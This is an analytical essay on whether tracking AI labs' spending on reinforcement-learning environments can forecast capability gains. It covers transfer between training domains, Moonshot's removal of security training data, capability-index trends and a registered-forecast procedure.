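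Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights for anyone to download and run, and did not want to release a record-breaking hacking tool. It therefore removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws, the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The predecessor scored 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

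Most of the improvement therefore survived:

(81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 ÷ 57.2 = 83%

The share is smaller in log-odds, at 73%, because the last few points before 100% are the hardest to gain. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

How much of the gain survived without the security material depends on assumptions about the test, which Moonshot has not published. If 5% of the tasks were impossible, the version with the security material would have solved almost all the others, and the surviving share of the gain, measured in log-odds, would fall to 66%. The scores also count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which pushes strong models' scores towards 100%. If every task were equally hard, the three scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 13% for K3, 54% with the security material and 43% without it, and 72% of the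 gain in points would survive.

| Way of measuring the gain | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Percentage points, as published | 83% |
| Log-odds | 73% |
| Percentage points on a single attempt (estimated) | 72% |
| Log-odds, if 5% of tasks are impossible | 66% |

All four figures suggest that at least two thirds of the gain did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. But the filter surely missed some security material, because ordinary programming data includes many fixes for security bugs, and a filter that keeps general coding will keep some of them. A perfect filter might have reduced the gain more. Moonshot also hasn't said how much security material there was to begin with. If there was very little, the experiment shows that a little security training adds almost ten points, which is quite a lot, but it doesn't show how much a lab would gain by buying thousands of security tasks.

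Better coding does not easily explain the exploit gain that remained in the released model. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%, a gain of only 0.22 in log-odds, compared with the released model's gain of 2.14 on exploits. Either the coding test is a poor measure of the relevant skill, or something else raised the exploit score.

K3 may have been unusually bad at exploits for such a capable model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July 2026, testers from the US and UK institutes found that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Claude, as a US official has alleged,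 and Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking requests. K3 would then have learned Claude's programming skills without its exploit skills. Further RL could have closed that gap quickly because K3 already had the general ability. If this is right, the comparison overstates how much hacking ability a lab should normally expect from general training.

### Mathematics without a shopping list

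In early 2026 nobody reported a boom in mathematics environments, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the domain might be shrinking. That autumn, AI proved several major conjectures. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle.

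OpenAI does not seem to have published which training tasks led to its results, so it is impossible to tell how much came from practice on mathematics, general RL, better pretraining or letting the model think for longer. None of these would necessarily show up as purchases of mathematics environments.

Mathematics is cheap to train on because checking an answer costs almost nothing, even when the answer is a proof rather than a number. The verifier for a proof is usually a proof checker such as Lean, a free program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. A person or program writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof, and Lean checks it.

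The same checker works for every theorem, so a new theorem needs only a new statement, while an accounting task needs its own files, its own rubric and an accountant to write them. Google DeepMind took advantage of this to train AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to DeepMind's announcement, a language model translated ordinary problems into formal ones, and AlphaProof trained by proving or disproving millions of them. By comparison, a million office tasks at $500 each would cost $500 million.

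A proof checker is also hard to cheat. The main weakness is the translation into Lean, since a badly translated theorem may be trivial to prove, and Lean will still accept the proof. A lab needs people or models to catch such errors, but that is much less work than writing rubrics.

Lean does not seem to explain the autumn's results. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October and the Lean version was ready the next day, which suggests that the models first worked it out in ordinary mathematical language. Lean may have mattered more for confirming that proof than for finding it. Either way, spending on environments was unlikely to give a warning, because a lab can increase its training on mathematics many times over and spend almost all the extra money on computing.

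### What controlled studies of transfer have found

The results in hacking and mathematics are hard to interpret because the labs changed many things at once. Academic researchers have run better-controlled experiments on small open models, training them on one kind of work and testing them on others.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these studies. The team collected 92,000 checkable tasks in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. They compared models trained on a single domain with models trained on a mixture. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science, even when trained on other domains. They improved much at logic, simulation and table questions only when they practised those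 tasks.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues explain the difference by pretraining. The web is full of mathematics, code and science, so a model already has knowledge in those domains, and almost any reasoning practice can help it use that knowledge. Its pretraining data contains far fewer logic puzzles and odd tables. This explanation fits hacking fairly well, because programmers have written publicly about security flaws for decades. It also fits the narrow gains in finance, since banks don't publish their spreadsheets and models had apparently not learned the conventions of the job.

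In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models that other groups had trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled test, training copies of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, some by RL and others by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The copies trained by RL also improved in other domains, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at general tasks.

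So two labs could buy the same tasks and get quite different amounts of transfer. If trailing labs prefer fine-tuning, as one founder told Barber and Denain, their purchases should improve the targeted domain but little else. The result also makes The Decoder's explanation of K3 more plausible, since a model that mostly imitated Claude's answers would have been unlikely to improve at things Claude refused to do.

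Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared open models before and after RL training, and also trained their own models on single domains. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to their training data. Training on mathematics improved performance on code, and vice versa, but gains elsewhere were inconsistent and could vanish in fields that rely on a different kind of reasoning, such as law or medicine.

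The disagreement with Huan and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Training on mathematics can improve coding and planning without improving legal analysis, so the average improvement depends on which tests the researchers include. The planning puzzle result in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is consistent with this, since the small model that improved had trained only on mathematics.

These studies mostly use short questions. Surge's study of a simulated customer support organisation, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, is closer to what labs buy. Besides new customer support tasks, Mehta and colleagues tested the trained model on three benchmarks they had not trained it for:

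| Test | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the gain in customer support |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same environment | 11.4 | 100% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (serving a shop's customers) | 7.4 | 65% |
| Toolathlon (jobs that combine many software tools) | 6.8 | 60% |
| BFCL Parallel (calling several tools at once) | 4.5 | 39% |

More than half the gain carried over to two of the three other tests. But all three involve using software tools to carry out instructions, so they are similar to the training task. The table includes no tests of coding or mathematics.

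The studies suggest that transfer is strongest between tasks with the same structure and in domains covered in pretraining. Forecasters can't use these findings to estimate how large the effect will be at a leading lab, because the academic models were much smaller than frontier models and received far less training. Transfer might be greater in larger models because they start with more knowledge, or smaller because general training has already produced the easy gains.

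### What a map of transfer would need

A forecaster could use these results by making a table with the domains a lab trains on down the side and the domains to be forecast along the top. Each cell would hold an estimate of how much training in one domain improves another. The forecast for a domain is then a sum:

G_b = T_1b × X_1 + T_2b × X_2 + … + T_nb × X_n

G_b is the expected gain in domain b, X_1 is the amount of new training in the first domain, and T_1b is the effect of that training on b. Spending within domain b is only one term in the sum.

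Take an invented example. A lab is about to do enough new training to raise its coding score by 0.6 in log-odds and its office-work score by 0.8. It has bought nothing for security. If each unit of coding gain comes with a gain of 1.0 in hacking, and each unit of office-work gain with 0.1, the forecast for hacking is:

1.0 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.68

A forecaster who tracked only security spending would have predicted no gain beyond the existing trend.

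The table can't be symmetric, because coding practice might help a great deal with spreadsheets while spreadsheet practice may do little for coding. It would also need separate entries for RL and imitation, and it would have to account for diminishing returns, since the ten-thousandth coding task probably improves hacking ability less than the first.

The domains would have to be narrower than the ones vendors use. "Security" is too broad because finding flaws and exploiting them improved by different amounts in both Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. "Coding" is also too broad. Z.ai's gain on ExploitBench was about one and a half times its gain on DeepSWE, but only about 60% of its gain on Terminal-Bench 3.0. On Moonshot's numbers, the exploit gain was about ten times the coding gain. A forecaster would have to choose the coding test before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could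 produce almost any answer.

With ten domains, the table has 100 cells, but filling it takes only ten training runs, each on a single domain and tested on all ten. Those runs and an untrained comparison model would give a first version, and repeating each run three times would show how much of it was noise. Single-domain runs would miss the effects of combining domains, though. Coding and long office tasks might together teach a persistence that neither teaches alone, and labs now train on hundreds of domains at once.

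Moonshot's method instead removes one domain from training, which is probably more useful for large models. A lab trains on everything, then trains again without that domain, and the difference shows what the domain added to the rest. This is expensive because each comparison requires another large run, and only the labs can do it. Moonshot's comparison seems to be the only one published so far for a leading model's hacking ability.

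### Would coding spending have foretold the cyber jump?

Spending on environments would have pointed to the right domain. By January 2026 coding was the largest area of demand, and Anthropic had long concentrated on it. Hacking involves reading code, writing programs and running commands for hours, so even a rough map of transfer between domains would have shown that training on coding greatly improves hacking. In September 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments. That was seven months before Mythos Preview, which is about how long purchases take to affect a model.

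Predicting the jump is much harder. Labs had been buying coding environments heavily since 2024, so the upward trend in hacking that Epoch measured presumably already included transfer from coding. To forecast a jump to seven months ahead of that trend, an outsider would have needed to see coding spending accelerate in late 2025, and nobody has published figures by domain that could show this.

The benchmarks gave a faint warning. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly tested model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, at the end of 2025, and that closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026. Epoch lists Mythos Preview at 29.2%. A forecast based only on the earlier scores would have been zero. Someone who also knew how quickly models were improving at long coding tasks would have had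 good reason to doubt that forecast, but not to expect the jump in April specifically.

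## Does spending on environments push progress above its trend?

Spending on environments probably hasn't pushed overall AI progress above its trend so far. A broad index of AI capability rose at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in the year before, although labs were buying many more environments. But spending could affect which domains improve fastest.

### Greenblatt's argument

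In 2025 some people expected a leap in capability once labs replaced their poor early environments with good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025) that this was unlikely. He expected better environments to drive much of the progress of the next year or two, but he thought they had also driven much of the progress since late 2024, so the trend already included such improvements. If labs stopped finding them, progress would fall below the trend.

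A simple formula shows how this could work. It isn't Greenblatt's, and it assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of spending, much as Fu and colleagues' coding scores rose with the logarithm of training steps:

yearly gain = b × ln(this year's spending ÷ last year's spending)

If spending triples every year, capability rises by 1.1b each year, where b is a constant. Capability then follows a straight line while spending grows from $100 million to $2.7 billion in three years. To double the slope, labs would have to multiply their spending by nine each year.

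Greenblatt didn't rule out a break in the trend. He counted perhaps two very large ones in the previous 20 years, deep learning at scale and then large-scale pretraining. He thought RL and reasoning models had probably made progress somewhat faster in 2025, but hadn't caused a break as large as either of those.

Greenblatt had once been more open to a leap in capability. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one possible leap, in which models would have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. That leap didn't happen, but the horizon did grow faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically.

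Greenblatt also estimated what labs could afford. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in total in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. Five percent of those budgets would be $1.5 billion and $300 million. With $1 billion, a lab could buy 10 million environments at $100 each (about an hour of a software engineer's time), a million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000. He expected the increase to take time because much of the work might need a lot of human labour.

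The $1 billion that Anthropic was reportedly discussing that month is a sixth of a $6 billion budget, but the budget was growing too. Anthropic will spend about $20 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2026 if its spending in the second half of the year stays at the second quarter's level, and $1 billion is a twentieth of that. If spending on environments has grown about as fast as other spending, that growth keeps the existing trend going.

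### Greenblatt's replies to objections

One objection is that the gains from good environments had not arrived yet. If labs had trained mostly on bad ones until then, the trend would include little of that benefit. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as useful, and that labs routinely shift effort this way. He argued that progress would speed up only if environments were *much* more useful than the work they replaced, and he saw little public evidence of that.

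Google's progress fits this reply. Kourabi and Patel think Google used less than 5% as much computing to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. The model still set a record on Epoch AI's capability index in March 2025, so a lab could evidently reach the frontier while putting most of its effort into things other than post-training.

Models might also learn to build their own good environments. Greenblatt expected them to help more and more, but saw no reason to expect a sudden change within a year. Engineers need perhaps a few days to create a good new class of environment, so he guessed that a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to do this, which he put about three years away. Automatic pipelines soon produced tens of thousands of coding environments, but these were many examples of one familiar kind, and environments for office work still needed experts.

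A third possibility was that labs were mismanaging their largest training runs and would leap ahead once they fixed their mistakes. Greenblatt thought labs would always make such mistakes, because each run is bigger than the last. He also thought the losses were limited, because a lab that can't get a huge run to work can do one a quarter of the size, and even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

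There were also rumours that OpenAI had found a much better way to check answers, after one of its models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt guessed that this was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering.

### The case for faster progress

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize had made a more hopeful case in August 2025. They argued that poor tasks waste computing, which would mean that better tasks let a lab get more from the same amount. Their estimate works out at $7.50 per rollout, while Greenblatt's range was $0.10 to $1. But he thought a hard software task might use up to $1,000 of computing over a training run, which would justify paying a lot for the task. Mechanize and Greenblatt therefore agree that good environments are valuable, but the gains from them could already be part of the trend.

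Erdil also argues that past scores are a poor guide to work AI can barely do. This is a more direct challenge, but it applies mainly to new domains, where there is hardly any trend to extend.

Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that major gains were coming from more computing for RL. Their best example was OpenAI's 18 months of progress on a single base model. They also believe that access to purchased environments contributed hugely to the improvement of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Kimi K2 gained 5.5 points on Epoch's index between July and November 2025, only slightly more than the frontier's trend of about 4.5 points over the same period. The November version had also been trained to reason at length before answering.

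Kourabi and Patel predicted that OpenAI's progress would become "even more rapid" because it had fixed its problems with pretraining, so their prediction doesn't depend on environments speeding up.

### The index stayed on its line

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. It found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Those models were the first major products of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so labs probably pushed progress above its old trend when they *began* this kind of training.

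It's hard to say how much of that was due to RL. Epoch AI points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* that within the same few months, labs also started using more computing for each answer and having models write out their reasoning.

The faster trend then continued. A straight line fitted to the six record-setting models released between September 2024 and August 2025, just before Greenblatt wrote, again has a slope of 14 points a year. The table extends that line to the dates of later records.

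| Record-setting model | Released | Score predicted by the line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

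The scores start below the line and end slightly above it, which could be a weak sign of acceleration. But most of them are uncertain by two or three points either way. By mid-August no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, so the frontier was then two points below the line. Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in September 2025, because it uses Epoch's scores as they stood a year later.

Fleet's annualised revenue grew about sixtyfold between late 2025 and mid-2026, and the index shows no sign of a similar surge. Environments can take up to a year to affect a released model, though, so some of the effect may not have appeared by August.

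*METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which raises growth from roughly threefold a year to tenfold. Those models came out in 2024 and 2025, so this is probably the same acceleration that Epoch found, and it isn't evidence about 2026.

Both measures could also miss a newer acceleration. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

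### Pretraining sped up instead

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the next token)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this measure, also called log-perplexity. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. By the formula, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

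Environments are unlikely to be the main cause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. Environments might have helped a little, because labs reuse rollouts in earlier stages of training, and practice at coding could make code easier for a model to predict.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary cause. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. That would fit Kourabi and Patel's remark in January that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining. It would also make the old rate a poor baseline, because that rate came from a period when OpenAI's pretraining was hardly improving.

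In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Surprisingly, broader measures of capability did not also speed up. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that differences in how well models use additional output tokens might explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while Epoch's index and METR's own do not.

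One source of progress may also have partly replaced another. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all the improvement came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining started contributing again, yet the frontier kept rising at about 14 points a year. If the index is accurate, RL may have been adding less than before, even as labs bought more environments. That would be close to Greenblatt's view that a steady trend depends on a changing mix of advances.

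### Anthropic's faster year

Anthropic's own models did start improving faster. The first clear sign was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which by one estimate delivered more than eight months of normal progress in two months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was based on an investigation with deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

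Capability rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, according to the assessment summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), and AI's contribution to Anthropic's research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide range for the increase, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

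Epoch's public scores show a smaller acceleration. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between June 2024 and September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. If we measure to Claude Opus 5 in July instead, the later rate is only about 1.35 times the earlier one.

Part of the change may have been a one-time jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew Anthropic's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this matched the data quite well. Mythos Preview was probably a much larger model than its predecessors, which could explain the jump but not the steeper slope.

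Estimates of AI's contribution also differ. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, and counting the extra computing brings AI's share below half.

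Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because RL made progress easier, without any increase in research effort. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist takes this idea further in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did.

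If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic is the best example of RL lifting a lab above its own trend, and the timing of its reported plan to spend $1 billion on environments roughly fits. But the frontier as a whole stayed near its trend, because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI for much of that period. If the other explanations are right, environments account for less of Anthropic's rise. The explanations may overlap, since an AI that speeds up research can also help build environments, but the public evidence doesn't show how much this happened at Anthropic.

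### Single domains can still move

Greenblatt's argument is about total progress. His reply to the first objection supports tracking domains separately, because he assumes that labs constantly move effort between areas. If a lab moves effort from mathematics to finance, average progress may stay on trend while finance rises above its own trend and mathematics falls below its own.

GPT-5.4, for example, scored 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, almost exactly the gain expected from the trend over the 12 weeks between them. But progress was very uneven across individual tests, ranging from a gain of 1.21 in log-odds on OSWorld-Verified to a small loss on FinanceAgent.

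Epoch's study of the 2024 acceleration also found uneven progress, with three of its four measures speeding up. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress there may have stayed on its earlier trend because recent RL training did not focus on that kind of work. One would expect this pattern if RL training speeds up progress in particular domains, though Epoch proposed the explanation after seeing the results.

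The logarithmic formula suggests why newer domains might jump. In the earlier invented example, spending on coding environments rose by half and spending on office work rose tenfold. If b is the same for both, the formula gives a gain of 0.4b for coding and 2.3b for office work. But if spending on office work kept growing tenfold every year, the large gains would become part of its trend. A forecaster should therefore look for changes in how fast spending grows.

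None of this weakens the claim that spending shows what labs are aiming at. If labs constantly shift their effort, their purchases are one of the few signs of these shifts that outsiders can see.

Testing whether domains improve faster when spending on them grows is hard because a better base model can lift many domains at once. A forecaster has to subtract that general improvement as well as the domain's own trend. Suppose finance scores rise by 0.9 in log-odds in a year when their trend predicted 0.5, and other domains beat their trends by 0.2. Finance beat its trend by 0.4, but spending on finance could explain only the 0.2 that other domains didn't share. The comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 has this problem, because Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3. Some of the gain in finance and computer use could have come from better pretraining, although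 a better base model should also have helped on the tests that barely moved.

The third claim, that outsiders can see the spending before a benchmark shows the gain, doesn't depend on whether total progress is on trend. But this early warning would add little to forecasts of the overall index, since a straight line drawn in September 2025 came within 2.3 points of every later record through June 2026. It would help more in a domain where labs have only just started buying environments and there are too few past scores to draw a line.

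## Could an outsider track the spending and make a tested forecast from it?

An outsider could track the spending and test a forecast based on it, but only roughly. They could collect enough public information to rank kinds of work by how fast spending on them seems to be growing, publish the ranking before a model comes out, and score it afterwards. Most of the spending estimates would be guesses, though, and it would take a dozen or more model releases to find out whether the forecasts were better than chance.

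### The public signs

Job advertisements are probably the earliest sign, because a lab has to hire people before it can build anything. Barber and Denain cite postings by xAI and Anthropic as evidence that labs build environments themselves, which wouldn't show up in vendors' revenue. But one advertisement may fill a single job or two hundred, and an opening for a finance specialist may be for selling to banks rather than building environments. Labs also take advertisements down, so a forecaster would need to save copies regularly.

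The economists Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used job postings in a similar way in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*. They wanted to judge which new technologies would spread widely through the economy, and chose job postings partly because older methods rely on hindsight. They concluded that machine learning and related data science were relatively likely to spread widely. However, they were predicting how widely a technology would be useful, not how fast it would improve.

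Hiring paid experts is a more specific sign, because a lab that hires 100 bankers is obviously interested in banking. Kourabi and Patel report that such contracts typically last at least a quarter, so the hiring starts well before the tasks are finished. The public may still hear about it late, as it did with OpenAI's Mercury project. Experts also grade models and write test questions, so their hiring doesn't always lead to training. This is less of a problem for whole environments. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that labs request them for RL perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

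Partnerships with software makers show which programs a lab wants its models to use. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to Benchling, 10x Genomics and PubMed, a database of medical papers. These connections let Claude look things up for customers, which would be useful even if Anthropic never trained it on Benchling tasks. Labs often announce partnerships when they launch the product, so any training for it is probably over by then.

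Funding rounds are easy to find and have a date and an amount, but they come late. Halluminate started in 2024 and had raised $8.5 million before the $30 million round that Shao reported on 1 October 2026. By then four labs were already paying customers, according to the company. By the earlier estimates for checking, training and release, a task delivered that day could affect a model released between late November and late March. Tasks delivered in the spring could already have affected a released model.

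Some funding rounds are also hard to assign to a domain. Plato, whose $16 million round Stanciuc reported on 28 October, works in five fields, so a forecaster would have to guess each field's share. The $40 million that Dina reported for Bespoke Labs is even harder to assign, because the company simulates entire firms.

Open collections let anyone count environments by domain, but the counts don't reflect what labs buy. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes hundreds of environments on Prime Intellect's hub, including games, adapted benchmarks and tasks recreated from research papers. The main list in Hugging Face's *Environments* has 35 entries, of which at least eight are games or mazes and two are about finance. Labs surely don't spend four times as much on games as on finance. Another entry contains 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks, but a simple count would give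 it the same weight as a single game.

Counting research papers has a similar problem. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) labels more than 200 influential papers on environments by hand and another 1,983 with a language model. The labels include each environment's main domain, so an outsider could count papers by domain and year. But the count would mostly measure what interests academics, and papers appear after the environments exist.

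Some developers publish an exact number of tasks, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. They release the number with the model, which is too late to forecast that model's capabilities. It could help forecast the next model's capabilities if the developer published comparable counts each time. The leading American labs don't seem to publish such counts.

Securities filings are the most reliable source for total spending but the least useful for comparing domains. Coverage of Anthropic's prospectus, for example, gave no figure for environments. A vendor's filing would probably be more informative. If Mercor went public, US accounting rules would require it to report its revenue from any customer that accounted for at least 10% of the total, though not the customer's name.

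### What these signs miss

Environments that companies build in-house are probably the largest gap in the spending an outsider can track. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a Reuters report from April 2026 that Meta had started to record employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. Barber and Denain say that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can turn its users' work into training tasks. Neither company needs an environment vendor for this.

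Any training that Google does on its own office programs would be just as hard to see. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has made it harder for others to scrape data from products such as Gmail. Rivals may therefore have to pay more for an equally good copy, which would raise their spending without any increase in training.

Exclusive contracts also distort the figures. If a lab's spending on a domain rose 4.5-fold only because it switched to exclusive deals, the natural log of that spending would rise by 1.5, enough to put almost any domain at the top of a ranking.

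Automatic generation has the opposite effect, because it lets a lab get far more training material for less money. A forecaster should therefore record both the number of tasks and their cost when both are public.

Spending can also stay low because vendors can't keep up with demand. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks without lowering quality. Slow growth in spending on a domain such as medicine might therefore mean that labs want more tasks than vendors can supply.

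Sellers choose what to announce, so the public record contains far more about companies that are raising money or looking for customers than about others. A vendor with one large, secret contract has no reason to disclose it. Halluminate is the best public source on finance mostly because its chief executive gave a reporter a revenue range and a customer count. A forecaster could easily mistake one company's publicity for fast growth in its domain.

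### A procedure

Nobody can remove these gaps, but a forecaster can stop them from becoming excuses after the results are in. That means making every choice in advance:

1. **Fix the domains and tests.** Ten domains would be a reasonable start, with at least two tests for each. One of the two should come from an organisation that neither builds models nor sells training data.
2. **Record only what was public on a chosen date.** A forecast dated 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, could have used Bloomberg's report on Mercury. It could not have used Kourabi and Patel's account of OpenAI's website copies, which appeared in January.
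3. **Estimate spending in each domain as a range.** Note the source of each figure and whether the source sells environments.
4. **Calculate growth as well as level.** Compare this year's growth with last year's, since steady growth in spending may already be part of a domain's trend.
5. **Adjust for transfer.** Add the expected effect of training in other domains, using a map of transfer like the one described earlier.
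6. **Forecast each domain's gain beyond its trend baseline.** For a domain with fewer than three past scores, use the average trend of the other domains and give a wider range.
7. **Register the forecast.** Publish it with a date, the tests, the definition of a jump and the model releases it covers.
8. **Score it after each release,** including the releases where it did badly.

A plain percentage rise exaggerates growth from a tiny base. Going from $0.5 million to $5 million is a tenfold increase, but it might buy only a few thousand tasks. One solution is to add a constant c, here $10 million, to both years:

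growth = ln((this year + c) ÷ (last year + c))

The rise from $0.5 million to $5 million then counts as 0.36 instead of 2.3. The choice of c is a judgment, so the forecaster has to register it too.

Small tests are noisy. If two models each score about 50% on a test with 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.2 in log-odds, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.28. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.13. A forecaster who counts a gain of 0.4 or more beyond the trend as a jump would see false jumps about 8% of the time on the 100-task test, even if the trend were exactly right. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat.

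The spending forecast also needs to be compared with the trend baseline and with Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index of how feasible RL training is for each kind of work, whose scores are free to download. If spending data can't improve on a ranking like this index, there is little point in collecting them. The index is fairly stable, since its occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from two other language models. But it may not separate the domains labs care about most, because the average scores are 56 for computer and mathematical occupations, 53 for office and administrative support, and 50 for business and financial occupations.

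### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster estimates spending in five domains, all of which had flat spending the year before, so this year's growth is new. Coding practice also helps with hacking and finance, and office practice helps a little with both. The forecaster therefore adds 1.0 to hacking and 0.3 to finance for each unit of growth in coding spending, and 0.1 to hacking and 0.2 to finance for each unit of growth in office-work spending.

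| Domain | Last year | This year | Growth | Added for transfer | Total | Forecast rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | $10 million | $100 million | 1.70 | 0 | 1.70 | 1 |
| Finance | $20 million | $60 million | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 2 |
| Medicine | $5 million | $20 million | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Hacking | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4 |
| Coding | $400 million | $600 million | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 5 |

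Coding received more new money than all the other domains combined, but it ranks last in the forecast because the forecast is about gains beyond the trend. Hacking would have ranked last without the adjustment for transfer.

A lab then releases a model. Tests in unrelated fields suggest that general improvements raised scores in every domain by 0.2 in log-odds beyond the trend, so the forecaster subtracts both that 0.2 and the domain's own trend from each domain's gain.

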